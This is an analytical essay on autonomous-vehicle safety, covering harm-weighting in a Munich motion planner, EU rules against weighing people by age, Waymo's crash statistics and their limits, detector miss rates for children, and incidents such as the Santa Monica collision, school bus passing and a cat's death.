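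The correction can increase the expected number of injuries. Suppose a side impact gives anyone sitting on that side a 20% chance of serious injury, and every car has a driver but only 30% have a front passenger. An impact on the driver's side then seriously injures someone 20% of the time, and one on the passenger's side 6% of the time. If the planner can't detect who is inside, it would cause fewer injuries on average by hitting the passenger's side. But a passenger who is present still faces a 20% risk, and the uncorrected curve would expose her to extra crashes because other people's passenger seats are often empty. The symmetrical version gives up some expected safety to avoid that, which seems fair, though it is a moral decision as much as a statistical one.

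It would be better to estimate the risk for each occupied seat. In *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, McMurry, Cormier and colleagues describe existing injury models as typically specific to certain occupant positions and directions of force, so the medical side of such an estimate is feasible. Knowing which seats are occupied is harder. Geisslinger lists the number and position of occupants and the safety equipment of other vehicles among the facts that an automated car doesn't have.

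The planner counts a full bus the same as an empty one of equal mass. If Lin's school bus, with 28 children and a driver, weighs 12,000 kg and hits a 2,000 kg car at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the invented coefficients give an H of 0.54 for the car and 0.016 for the bus. If 0.016 were each bus occupant's risk of serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries among the 29 of them would be 0.45, almost as many as for the car's lone occupant, but the planner counts only 0.016. The children's own mass slightly worsens this undercount, because a heavier bus has a smaller Δv and so a lower H.

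The function also has no input for age or frailty. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young adult to suffer a serious injury at the same Δv, but both get the same H. A child's score differs from an adult's only because of her lower mass, which raises her Δv by about 3% when a 2,000 kg car hits her.

The harm function leaves out animals entirely, so hitting a dog counts as no more harmful than hitting a cardboard box. Geisslinger acknowledges the omission and suggests animals as a subject for future work. Giving people priority doesn't require leaving animals out, because a planner could put every human risk first and still prefer an empty lane to one with a dog in it.

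### The rules against weighing people

The planner omits age deliberately, partly because of the law. In 2017, an expert commission convened by Germany's transport ministry issued 20 guidelines for automated driving. According to Geisslinger's summary, the guidelines give people priority over animals and property, forbid offsetting human lives against each other or sacrificing bystanders, and bar software from classifying people by personal characteristics such as age or gender.

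German legislation on autonomous driving followed, and the EU based its August 2022 type-approval rules on it. A vehicle model needs type approval before it can go on sale. According to Geisslinger, the EU rules forbid the system from weighing people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. The system also may not give less priority to protecting people outside the vehicle than people inside, which would rule out the occupants-first policy that von Hugo announced for Mercedes in 2016. It should also take the vulnerability of road users into account.

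The commission's argument starts from the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of Germany's constitution. Sacrificing an innocent person to save others would treat that person as a mere instrument. Programming a car to minimize casualties is different, because when the engineers write the software nobody knows who the victims will be. The commission thought such programming could be justified if it reduces every road user's risk to the same extent.

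Geisslinger considers that condition met, but the simulations support only the weaker claim that every group benefited. Compared with the baseline, the ethical planner reduced harm by 23% for its own occupants, 51% for people in other vehicles and 81% for vulnerable road users. An equal reduction for all would be a strange goal anyway, since it would forbid extra help for the people in most danger.

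The ban also responds to a proposal that cars use personal traits to decide whom to spare. The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world, asked whom a car should spare when the potential victims differed in age, gender, social status and other traits. Geisslinger reports that the rules and most later research rejected such traits as grounds for a decision. Using them would also raise practical problems, since a car would have to guess a stranger's age from a camera image in a fraction of a second, and manufacturers would need to collect personal data to train it.

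Age can enter an expected-harm sum in two ways, which face different objections. It can change the moral weight, so that an old person's death counts for less than a young person's. It can also change the severity, because an old person is more likely to be seriously injured in the same crash. Adjusting severity for age implies nothing about whose life matters more, and it would give old people more protection. The Munich planner does not use age in either way.

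One could still defend ignoring how injury severity varies with age. In a forced choice between two pedestrians, a car with accurate figures would steer toward the younger one because she is tougher, just as it would steer toward the motorcyclist with the helmet. That's a decent reason to ignore age in a forced choice, but a weak one when setting how much room a car leaves as it passes someone on an ordinary street. Giving an elderly man an extra half meter delays the passengers by perhaps a second. Read literally, the EU ban covers only unavoidable risks to life, so it may allow the extra room. Under a separate set of EU guidelines on trustworthy AI, developers should pay particular attention to vulnerable groups such as children.

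The planner meets the duty to consider vulnerability by sorting people into two coarse classes, protected and unprotected. "Unprotected" covers a toddler, a wheelchair user and a racing cyclist in a helmet. H is too low for people frailer than the average victim in the crash records and too high for sturdier people. The rule against using personal characteristics hides this difference in treatment in an average but doesn't remove it.

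Some refinements to the Munich function would not need any facts about the victim. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) uses 202 pedestrian crashes to estimate how injury risk depends on impact speed and the height of the vehicle's front end. The Munich function has no term for front-end height. A manufacturer knows this height for its own cars, so it could add that term without classifying anybody.

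### Kinetic energy and other people's viewpoints

Some newer work has a cruder measure of severity than the Munich planner. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, developed a fast method for calculating expected collision severity and demonstrated it with a formula based on kinetic energy:

s = w × m_e m_o / (2(m_e + m_o)) × (speed term)

Here m_e and m_o are the masses of the automated car and the other road user. The speed term depends on the type of collision. For example, it is v_e² + v_o² for a head-on crash and v_e² − v_o² when the car runs into the back of another vehicle. The factor w depends on which parts of the two vehicles touch. The researchers set it by hand, with the highest values for a front hitting a side and the lowest for rear collisions.

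When a moving car hits something stationary, the formula without w gives the energy that goes into crushed metal and heat. For the 2,000 kg car at 15 m/s, this energy is 135 kilojoules in a collision with the heavy vehicle, 75 with the small car, 9.7 with the cyclist and 2.2 with the stroller. A planner that minimized this figure would hit the stroller first, as it would under the smaller-object rule. To rank the stroller level with the small car, a designer would have to set w 34 times as high for strollers as for small cars.

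The speed terms are also rough. If a car at 30 m/s runs into one traveling at 25 m/s, the formula uses 275, while the square of the closing speed is 25. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose simple terms because the direction of travel is hard to include in an exact solution. But they present the formula as an example, their test cases involve only vehicles, and their method would also work with an injury curve like H in its place.

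A related paper from the same group, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, calculates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the car's side and once from the other road user's. The two results can differ because one party would suffer more in the crash, or because one has a worse view of the other. For instance, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect a safe gap while that driver doesn't know the car is there.

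The researchers compared three versions of their planner in 683 simulated scenarios. One minimized the car's own risk, one minimized the risk to everyone else, and one minimized the average of the two. Compared with the first version, the averaging version raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one scenario at a T-junction, the first version turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the averaging version waited for it to pass. The version that minimized only the risk to others had the highest overall risk because it put its own car in so much danger.

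The paper criticizes an earlier planner, evidently the Munich one, for considering risk only from the automated car's perspective and ignoring such differences. The criticism seems wrong about severity, since the Munich planner calculates Δv and H separately for each party. It is fair about predictability, because the Munich planner doesn't estimate how well a cyclist or another driver can predict the car's movements. Reliable models of this barely exist, so the researchers set other road users' uncertainty by hand in their own simulations, at low, moderate or high.

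## Crash counts as the measure of a safe robotaxi fleet

The Munich planner estimates harm before it happens, but once driverless cars carry passengers every day, their operator can count actual crashes. The usual summary is crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark rate for human drivers. Waymo publishes such a comparison for its robotaxis, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

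### How the comparison works

Waymo starts from the crash reports that operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA, and sorts the crashes into overlapping classes by outcome. The any-injury class includes crashes that hurt anyone, inside or outside the robotaxi. The airbag class includes crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle. The "serious injury or worse" class includes crashes for which a police report rates someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal.

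| Outcome class | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

The human benchmark comes from state police records and estimates of miles traveled. It covers only passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways. Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive, because danger varies a lot by place. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

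Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% after the correction. The other two classes have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

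It is easy to compare crash rates in mismatched units. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company divides its crashes by its own miles, so its rate is like the one in 100. Comparing that rate with national crashes divided by national miles would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are, because the average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo avoids the mistake by counting crashed vehicles in both rates.

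### What a count does well

Outsiders can check these numbers because Waymo publishes the miles driven in each area and the federal case number of every crash. A skeptic can look up a report and check whether the crash is in the right class. The count also includes crashes regardless of fault. If a company could leave out crashes caused by other drivers, it would have a long argument over each one and an interest in blaming the other driver.

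Insurance claims also favor Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. The reductions were nearly the same against people driving the newest cars. The reduction in injury crashes has also held as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% it now reports over 38 times the distance.

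One objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, and TechSpot reported that Waymo drove nearly half of its miles without passengers. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is a good answer, although the benchmark still doesn't adjust for some factors, such as the time of day.

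The count can also be broken down by crash type, which a single harm score usually doesn't allow. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, with cyclists by 86% and with motorcyclists by 82%, so the total does not hide an increase for any of these groups. The smallest reduction, 48%, was for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Some rear-end crashes are unavoidable, as in Goodall's example of a car stopped at a traffic light.

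Judging by the airbag figures, people in other cars seem to have benefited less than people in the robotaxis. Waymo reports that crashes in which an airbag opened in its own vehicle fell from 1.06 to 0.05 per million miles. Subtracting these from the totals leaves crashes in which airbags opened only in other vehicles, which fell from 0.55 to 0.24, or by 56%. Rear-end crashes may explain part of the difference, because the car behind takes the impact at its front, where its airbags respond.

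### Every crash counts once

Within a class, each crash adds one to the total, no matter who or how many people it hurts. If a robotaxi hit Lin's school bus and injured all 28 children, the any-injury class would rise by one, as it would for a sprained wrist. A death and a disabling leg injury each add one to the serious class. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a crash in Santa Monica. That crash could add no more to an injury class than one in which a robotaxi struck an adult.

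Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, partly so that the figures don't focus on its own passengers. The federal reports give only that worst injury, not the number of people hurt, so the same data can't be used to count injured people. A rate of injured people per mile would also change as the fleet grew, because more crashes would involve two robotaxis and the same injuries would be spread over more of the fleet's miles.

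In September 2026 Waymo converted its count of crashes into a count of people, writing that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. According to a footnote, this assumes at least one injured person per crash. That assumption does not quite support the claim. The benchmark for human drivers implies about 1,023 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 182, which is 841 fewer. But if the human drivers' crashes hurt one person each and Waymo's hurt an average of 1.5, the difference would be 1,023 − 273 = 750 people. The claim is probably true, since many ordinary crashes hurt more than one person, but confirming it would require counting the people injured.

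The comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched the robotaxi. Waymo set this limit to match police records, which leave out vehicles that made no contact. The comparison would therefore exclude the crash in Lin's example, in which a pickup truck hits children after the automated car turns out of its way.

### The rule of three

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes, compared with human drivers, rose from 91% in late 2025 to 92% in March 2026. Quartz (2026) reported 94% for the miles driven through March, and the September figure is 95%. These percentages rest on very few crashes. A 95% reduction, with 55 fewer crashes, implies that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes and that Waymo had three. Waymo gave 47 fewer crashes for the 94% reduction, which implies 50 for human drivers and three for Waymo.

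Three crashes are still enough to show a large benefit. By the usual statistical method, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%. The count for recent months could still rise, because Waymo doesn't class a crash as serious until it has the police report.

For rarer harms the fleet may have no events at all, and then a simple formula gives the most that a clean record can prove. If a harm occurs at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is

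P(none) = e^(−λN)

Setting the probability of no events in N miles to 5% gives λN = ln 20, or about 3, where λ is the event rate per mile. So after N miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, the probability of at least one event would have been above 95%.

The calculation is often easier with E, the number of events that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The upper bound is then 3/E times the human rate, so a clean record demonstrates an improvement only if E is above 3.

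Waymo (2026) does not draw this conclusion, but its Atlanta data are an example. Over Waymo's first 5.4 million miles there, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes, and Waymo had none. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's serious crash rate is therefore 3/1.2, or 2.5 times the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US road death rate at about 1.34 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused 3.6 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Its table also includes child pedestrian deaths, using an assumed round figure of 200 over the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

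| Harm | Expected from human drivers (E) | Upper bound if the fleet had none |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes, first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta | 1.2 | 2.5 times the human rate |
| Deaths, 271.3 million miles | 3.6 | 0.8 times the human rate |
| Deaths of children on foot, 271.3 million miles | 0.017 | 177 times the human rate |

So even a record with no deaths would only just show that the fleet does better than the national average, and the comparison is rough because that average includes freeways and country roads. But OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) mentions a fatal collision that involved a Waymo vehicle, though involvement does not imply fault. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the bound rises to 1.3 times the human rate. With two deaths, it becomes 6.3, and the fleet would need about 470 million miles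 to show any improvement. At four million miles a week, it should reach that distance around the middle of 2027.

Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths, so it does not report them separately. Its researchers instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulation matches real roads.

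Bringing the upper bound on the fleet's death rate for child pedestrians down to the human rate would take 48 billion miles, or about 230 years at the present pace. A fleet ten times as deadly to them as human drivers would still have had an 84% chance of killing none so far. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo pools miles from many software versions, so there is even less evidence about the current version.

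It is better to count less severe harms to the same group. Human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians over these miles, and Waymo had seven. If a tenth of the 93 involved children, E would be about 9, and a record with no injured children would already show a reduction of at least two-thirds. Waymo's published tables don't divide pedestrians by age, but a breakdown by age would reveal far more about children than waiting for deaths.

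### Harms that are not crashes

Some harms are not counted in any outcome class, however many miles the fleet drives. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a robotaxi blocked medics on their way to the scene. An official told Axios that the problem had no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026), but Waymo's crash figures would be the same if a patient had died because of the delay. The figures also leave out the times its cars illegally passed a school bus, and the injury classes do not count dogs killed by robotaxis.

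A CNN investigation published in June 2026, based on calls for service, police reports and city council meetings, found hundreds of incidents in which confused robotaxis had put people in potentially dangerous situations. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes some of these incidents. Cars entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians and drove into flooded streets, where one passenger escaped through a window. San Francisco residents described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs. The city's police often had to help with stalled cars, and sometimes with passengers who had fallen asleep drunk.

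Waymo responded that these incidents are a tiny fraction of its trips, and told CNN that it completes more than half a million rides a week. It also said it had more than halved its emergency calls about passengers and was working on the problems cities had raised. In an interview with CNN, Bryant Walker Smith described the change as swapping one set of transportation problems for another.

CNN's total includes harms that crash statistics leave out, but unlike Waymo's, it has no human benchmark. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* found no comparable statistics on human drivers who block ambulances, though two emergency doctors said it happens fairly often. By a rough comparison, robotaxis would have to cause about 55 additional deaths or serious injuries by means other than crashes to cancel their benefit in the most severe class of crashes, and CNN's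 findings are far below that. The incidents are a reason to measure more kinds of harm, but they are weak evidence that the fleet does more harm than good.

Crash counts could also encourage some of these failures. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely injure anyone, so a company judged only on injuries has little reason to discourage stopping, even in front of an ambulance. Software can also fail in many cars at once. Maxwell mentions a power outage in San Francisco that left robotaxis frozen across the city. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in those cities in May 2026 after cars drove onto flooded roads. The statistics in the previous section assume that crashes are independent of each other, so a long good record gives less assurance against a fault that thousands of cars share.

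Crash counts can miss a dangerous fault. In November 2026, Waymo recalled more than 4,400 vehicles because some had driven into closed freeway lanes, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. At least eight had done so between October 1 and November 6, and three more did after a software update meant to reduce the problem. A car that enters a closed lane can endanger a road crew, but if it hits nothing, it doesn't add to the crash count. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways in any case.

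Records of near misses would help reveal faults like this sooner, because near misses are much more common than deaths. According to CNN, federal and state rules don't require Waymo to track them fully. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill did not advance.

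## Children on the road

Waymo's published crash counts don't separate children from adults, so readers can learn little from them about how its cars treat children. A car that treats a child as a small adult may fail to detect her, or may detect her but predict that she will behave like an adult.

### How often detectors miss children

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detectors, programs that mark where people appear in a camera image. Four specialize in pedestrians, and four find many kinds of objects. The images came from four public datasets recorded by car-mounted cameras. Two annotators labeled the people in them as adults or children by appearance. Of the 20,115 age labels, only 591 were for children.

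The researchers later revised the paper and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the revised version, the detectors miss an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults.

| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (best for adults) | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| PRNet (worst for adults) | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight, by day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Average of all eight, at night | 37.7% | 63.2% |

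All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the ratio between the two miss rates was highest for the detectors with the best overall results. Cascade R-CNN missed children about five times as often as adults, while PRNet missed them only 1.4 times as often. Because children make up just 3% of the labels, Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate was still under 6%.

The gap also widened from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night, but this is much weaker evidence. The night percentages fit a sample of just 71 children, so one child more or less changes a detector's miss rate by 1.4 points. The gap grew for five detectors and shrank for three. (Both figures exceed the overall gap of 20 points because a larger share of the adults appeared in night images, which raises the overall miss rate for adults.)

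The first version also reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by 7.52 points, and King's College London included this result in its headline, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). In the revised version, the detectors miss light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often, by 0.44 points. The gap for children barely changed, from 19.67 points to 20.14.

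### Why size matters to a detector

Li and colleagues think the gap probably exists because children take up less of the image. Both children and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to have small outlines, which give a detector less visual information.

Suppose a detector becomes reliable once a person is 50 pixels tall in the image, and a 1.75 m adult reaches that height at 35 m. Height in the image is proportional to real height divided by distance, so a 1.2 m child reaches 50 pixels at 24 m and a 0.9 m toddler at 18 m. A car traveling at 15 m/s that takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 m/s each second needs 23.6 m to stop. It would stop 11 m short of the adult and less than half a meter short of the child, but it would hit the toddler at almost 9 m/s (about 20 mph).

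The tests also left out the people who are hardest to detect. Following common practice, the researchers labeled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, which would usually exclude a child stepping out from between two parked cars.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the newer YOLOv12, on pedestrians in different poses and with different joints out of view. It did not compare pedestrians by age. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. A parked car can therefore make an adult harder to detect by hiding their legs, and the same car may hide a small child completely.

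Robotaxis don't use any of these systems. Jie Zhang, a researcher on the first study, said in a King's College London press release that carmakers don't disclose their detection software but usually build it on the same open-source systems. Zhang was therefore "quite sure" that their software has the same problem. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the researchers didn't test a commercial system. Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar, which measure distance directly and don't need daylight.

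A moving car also gets many chances to detect the same person. If Cascade R-CNN missed a child in 27% of images and the misses were independent, it would miss her in five images in a row only about 0.1% of the time. Real misses are correlated, because a child who is small and in shadow in one image will probably be so in the next. The 20-point gap is good evidence that developers should measure miss rates for children separately, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often a robotaxi fails to detect a child.

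### Equal caution and unequal safety

A car has to predict what a child will do as well as detect her. Children run into the road more readily than adults, parked cars hide them more easily, and they gather in large numbers outside schools. A planner that is equally cautious around everyone therefore leaves children at greater risk than adults.

Suppose that 1% of adults and 5% of children standing at the curb step into the road as a car approaches, and that children are 3% of the people at the curb. A planner that ignores age would predict a chance of about 1.1% for each person. Its predictions would be well calibrated overall, but less than a quarter of the correct figure for children. If the car slows only when the predicted chance exceeds 2%, it will not slow for a child, although it would if the planner predicted the correct 5%.

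Passengers can be unpredictable too. KQED reported that in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency workers lifted it. The teenager had moderate injuries. A Waymo spokesperson said the teenager had opened the door while the car was moving at 35 mph and tried to leave before it stopped.

### The Santa Monica collision

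The best-known case of a robotaxi hitting a child happened in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 in the morning on January 23, 2026. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A Waymo car had just dropped off its passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left, empty, into a side street where five vehicles were waiting in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with the right side of its front end. She fell, then walked to the curb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

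According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo added that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That comparison takes the car's speed of 17 mph as given, so it tests how quickly the car reacted but not whether it was going too fast. A rough calculation can separate the two. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces the square by 253, and slowing from 17 to 14 reduces it by 93. With the same braking distance, cars starting at other speeds would have hit at roughly the following speeds.

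| Speed before braking | Impact speed, Waymo car | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | no impact | 11 mph |
| 17 mph | under 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 23 mph |

The real differences between the rows would probably be larger, since a faster car also travels farther before it starts to brake. On these figures, the Waymo car would have stopped in time if it had been going 2 mph slower, which would have added less than two seconds per 100 meters. At 25 mph, it would have hit her harder than the attentive human driver would have at 17 mph.

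According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was therefore well within the speed limit. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones while many human drivers don't, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. If other drivers usually pass that spot at 25 mph, Waymo's comparison understates how much safer its car was.

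But a car can be safer than a typical driver and still not be careful enough. Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It planned to examine how the software is meant to behave in school zones and "neighboring areas", which matters because children also cross the street outside the 15 mph zone.

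Neither investigation seems to have produced a finding yet. A November 2026 Reuters story in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions NHTSA's inquiry but gives no result.

### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, whether or not they can see a child.

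NHTSA began investigating Waymo over this rule in October 2025, after video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm on the other side. By November 20, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations that school year, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Reuters reported that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

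The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo decided to recall the software but continue service because it believed a recent update had already made the cars safe enough.

Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software is designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made the car drive on to clear the way. The software had recognized the bus, but as a vehicle that needed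 to get past rather than as a sign that children might be crossing. The update, which reached every car by November 17, 2025, stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's path over the possibility that children were crossing.

The violations continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 violations by then.

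In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, Claims Journal reported. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is somewhat encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

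Waymo has a partial defense. Riggs told KQED that he had looked into the Austin cases and that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. Human drivers break this rule too, and on January 12 five other vehicles passed the same bus. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses Waymo's cars have encountered, which NHTSA has asked the company to provide. Riggs also said that Waymo can update its whole fleet, so it shouldn't make the same error twice. A person's wrong answer caused the January case, so it doesn't quite refute him, but it shows that the same dangerous behavior can have several causes.

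Waymo stressed in its recall notice that nobody had been hit, but by the rule of three, 24 passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision is below about one in eight per pass. The true figure is surely much lower, but the law exists because avoiding a short wait doesn't justify even a small chance of hitting a child.

### Extra weight or extra caution

A designer could change an expected-harm sum in two ways to protect children better. The first is to give children extra weight, so that the same injury counts for more when the victim is a child. The second is to keep the weights equal but assign a higher collision probability to people whose movements are hard to predict, which would make the car slow down or leave more room.

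The two approaches often have the same effect on an ordinary street, because tripling either the weight or the probability triples the child's term in the sum. They differ in other situations, as the table shows for injuries of equal severity.

| Situation | Extra weight for children | Extra caution around unpredictable people |
|---|---|---|
| Child alone at the curb | more room | more room |
| Baby in a stroller that an adult is pushing steadily | more room | no extra room |
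| Drunk adult weaving along the curb | no extra room | more room |
| Unavoidable collision with either a child or an adult | hits the adult | no preference |

German and EU rules forbid weighing people by age when a risk to life is unavoidable. Extra caution around children doesn't break this rule, as the last row shows. If the car is certain to hit one of two people, it no longer needs to predict whether either will step out, so a child's unpredictability is no reason to protect her over an adult. Her life counts the same as the adult's throughout, and the car slows down earlier for her only because she is more likely to end up in front of it. It would do the same for an adult who was equally likely to do so.

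Observers can check a probability against how often children step out, but no such test exists for a moral weight. If 5% of children at the curb step out, a prediction of 15% is too high, whatever anyone thinks about the value of a child's life. A designer could triple the probability to get the result that the law forbids, but a calibration test would expose this as a weight labeled as a probability.

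Under a stricter reading of the German guidelines, software should not classify people by age at all. A planner that labels someone a child and then raises the estimated probability that they will step into the road might break that rule, even though it gives everyone equal weight. The designer can mostly avoid this by using other cues, such as the time of day, a nearby school, a stopped bus or a person's erratic movement. Adults near the school would get the same protection, which does no harm beyond a short delay.

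The case for giving children extra weight is that a child who dies usually loses more years of life than an adult, and that she has had less say in the risks she faces. If a car had to hit either a child or an adult, many people would find it natural for it to hit the adult. But the argument from years of life would also rank a 40-year-old above a 70-year-old, which fewer people would accept. Cars also very rarely face such a choice, but they pass schools every morning, so extra caution around children could probably prevent far more injuries to them than a rule about whom to hit. People who disagree about the value of a child's life can still agree on that caution.

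Driving more cautiously in certain places, unlike assigning a weight to children, also helps a child the software hasn't detected yet. A car that slows to 15 mph outside a school at drop-off time needs less distance to stop once a child comes into view.

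## Animals on the road

A car that slows down near a school also has more time to stop for a dog that runs into the road. The people who design driving software and crash records have mostly left open whether a car should slow down for the dog's own sake.

### The death of KitKat

KitKat was a tabby cat who lived at Randa's Market, a corner store in San Francisco's Mission District, and regularly visited the bars nearby. At about 11:40 p.m. on October 27, 2025, a Waymo car ran over him outside the store. He died soon afterward at an animal clinic.

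Waymo described the collision in its federal crash report, *Report 30270-12070* (NHTSA, 2025). The car had stopped at the curb and its passengers were getting in. The cat came off the sidewalk and sat in the road, partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched near the front of the car and appeared to reach for the cat. The cat moved farther under the car, and the pedestrian stepped back onto the sidewalk. The car then drove off, and its rear right tire hit the cat at about 5 mph.

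Waymo had given a shorter version on October 30, when it told Mission Local (2025), a neighborhood news site, that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But two witnesses said KitKat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before walking under it. Security footage released in December supported them. Mission Local reported that it showed the cat under the car, near the front right tire, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off.

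Waymo said it had left out the pedestrian, Meg Brigman, to avoid suggesting that she was to blame, according to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025). That is a decent reason to omit her, but it doesn't explain the word "darted". Waymo had filed the more accurate federal report in November, before the footage came out.

Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, blamed a lack of "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. She told Mission Local that the car immediately loses track of anything underneath it because automated vehicles don't have a memory. Her claim about memory is probably too broad, since the Munich planner uses up to two seconds of each road user's past movement. But two seconds would not help with a cat that had been under the car for 25 seconds. Waymo confirmed that its cars have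 no sensors underneath, and experts told Mission Local that such sensors would quickly get too dirty to work.

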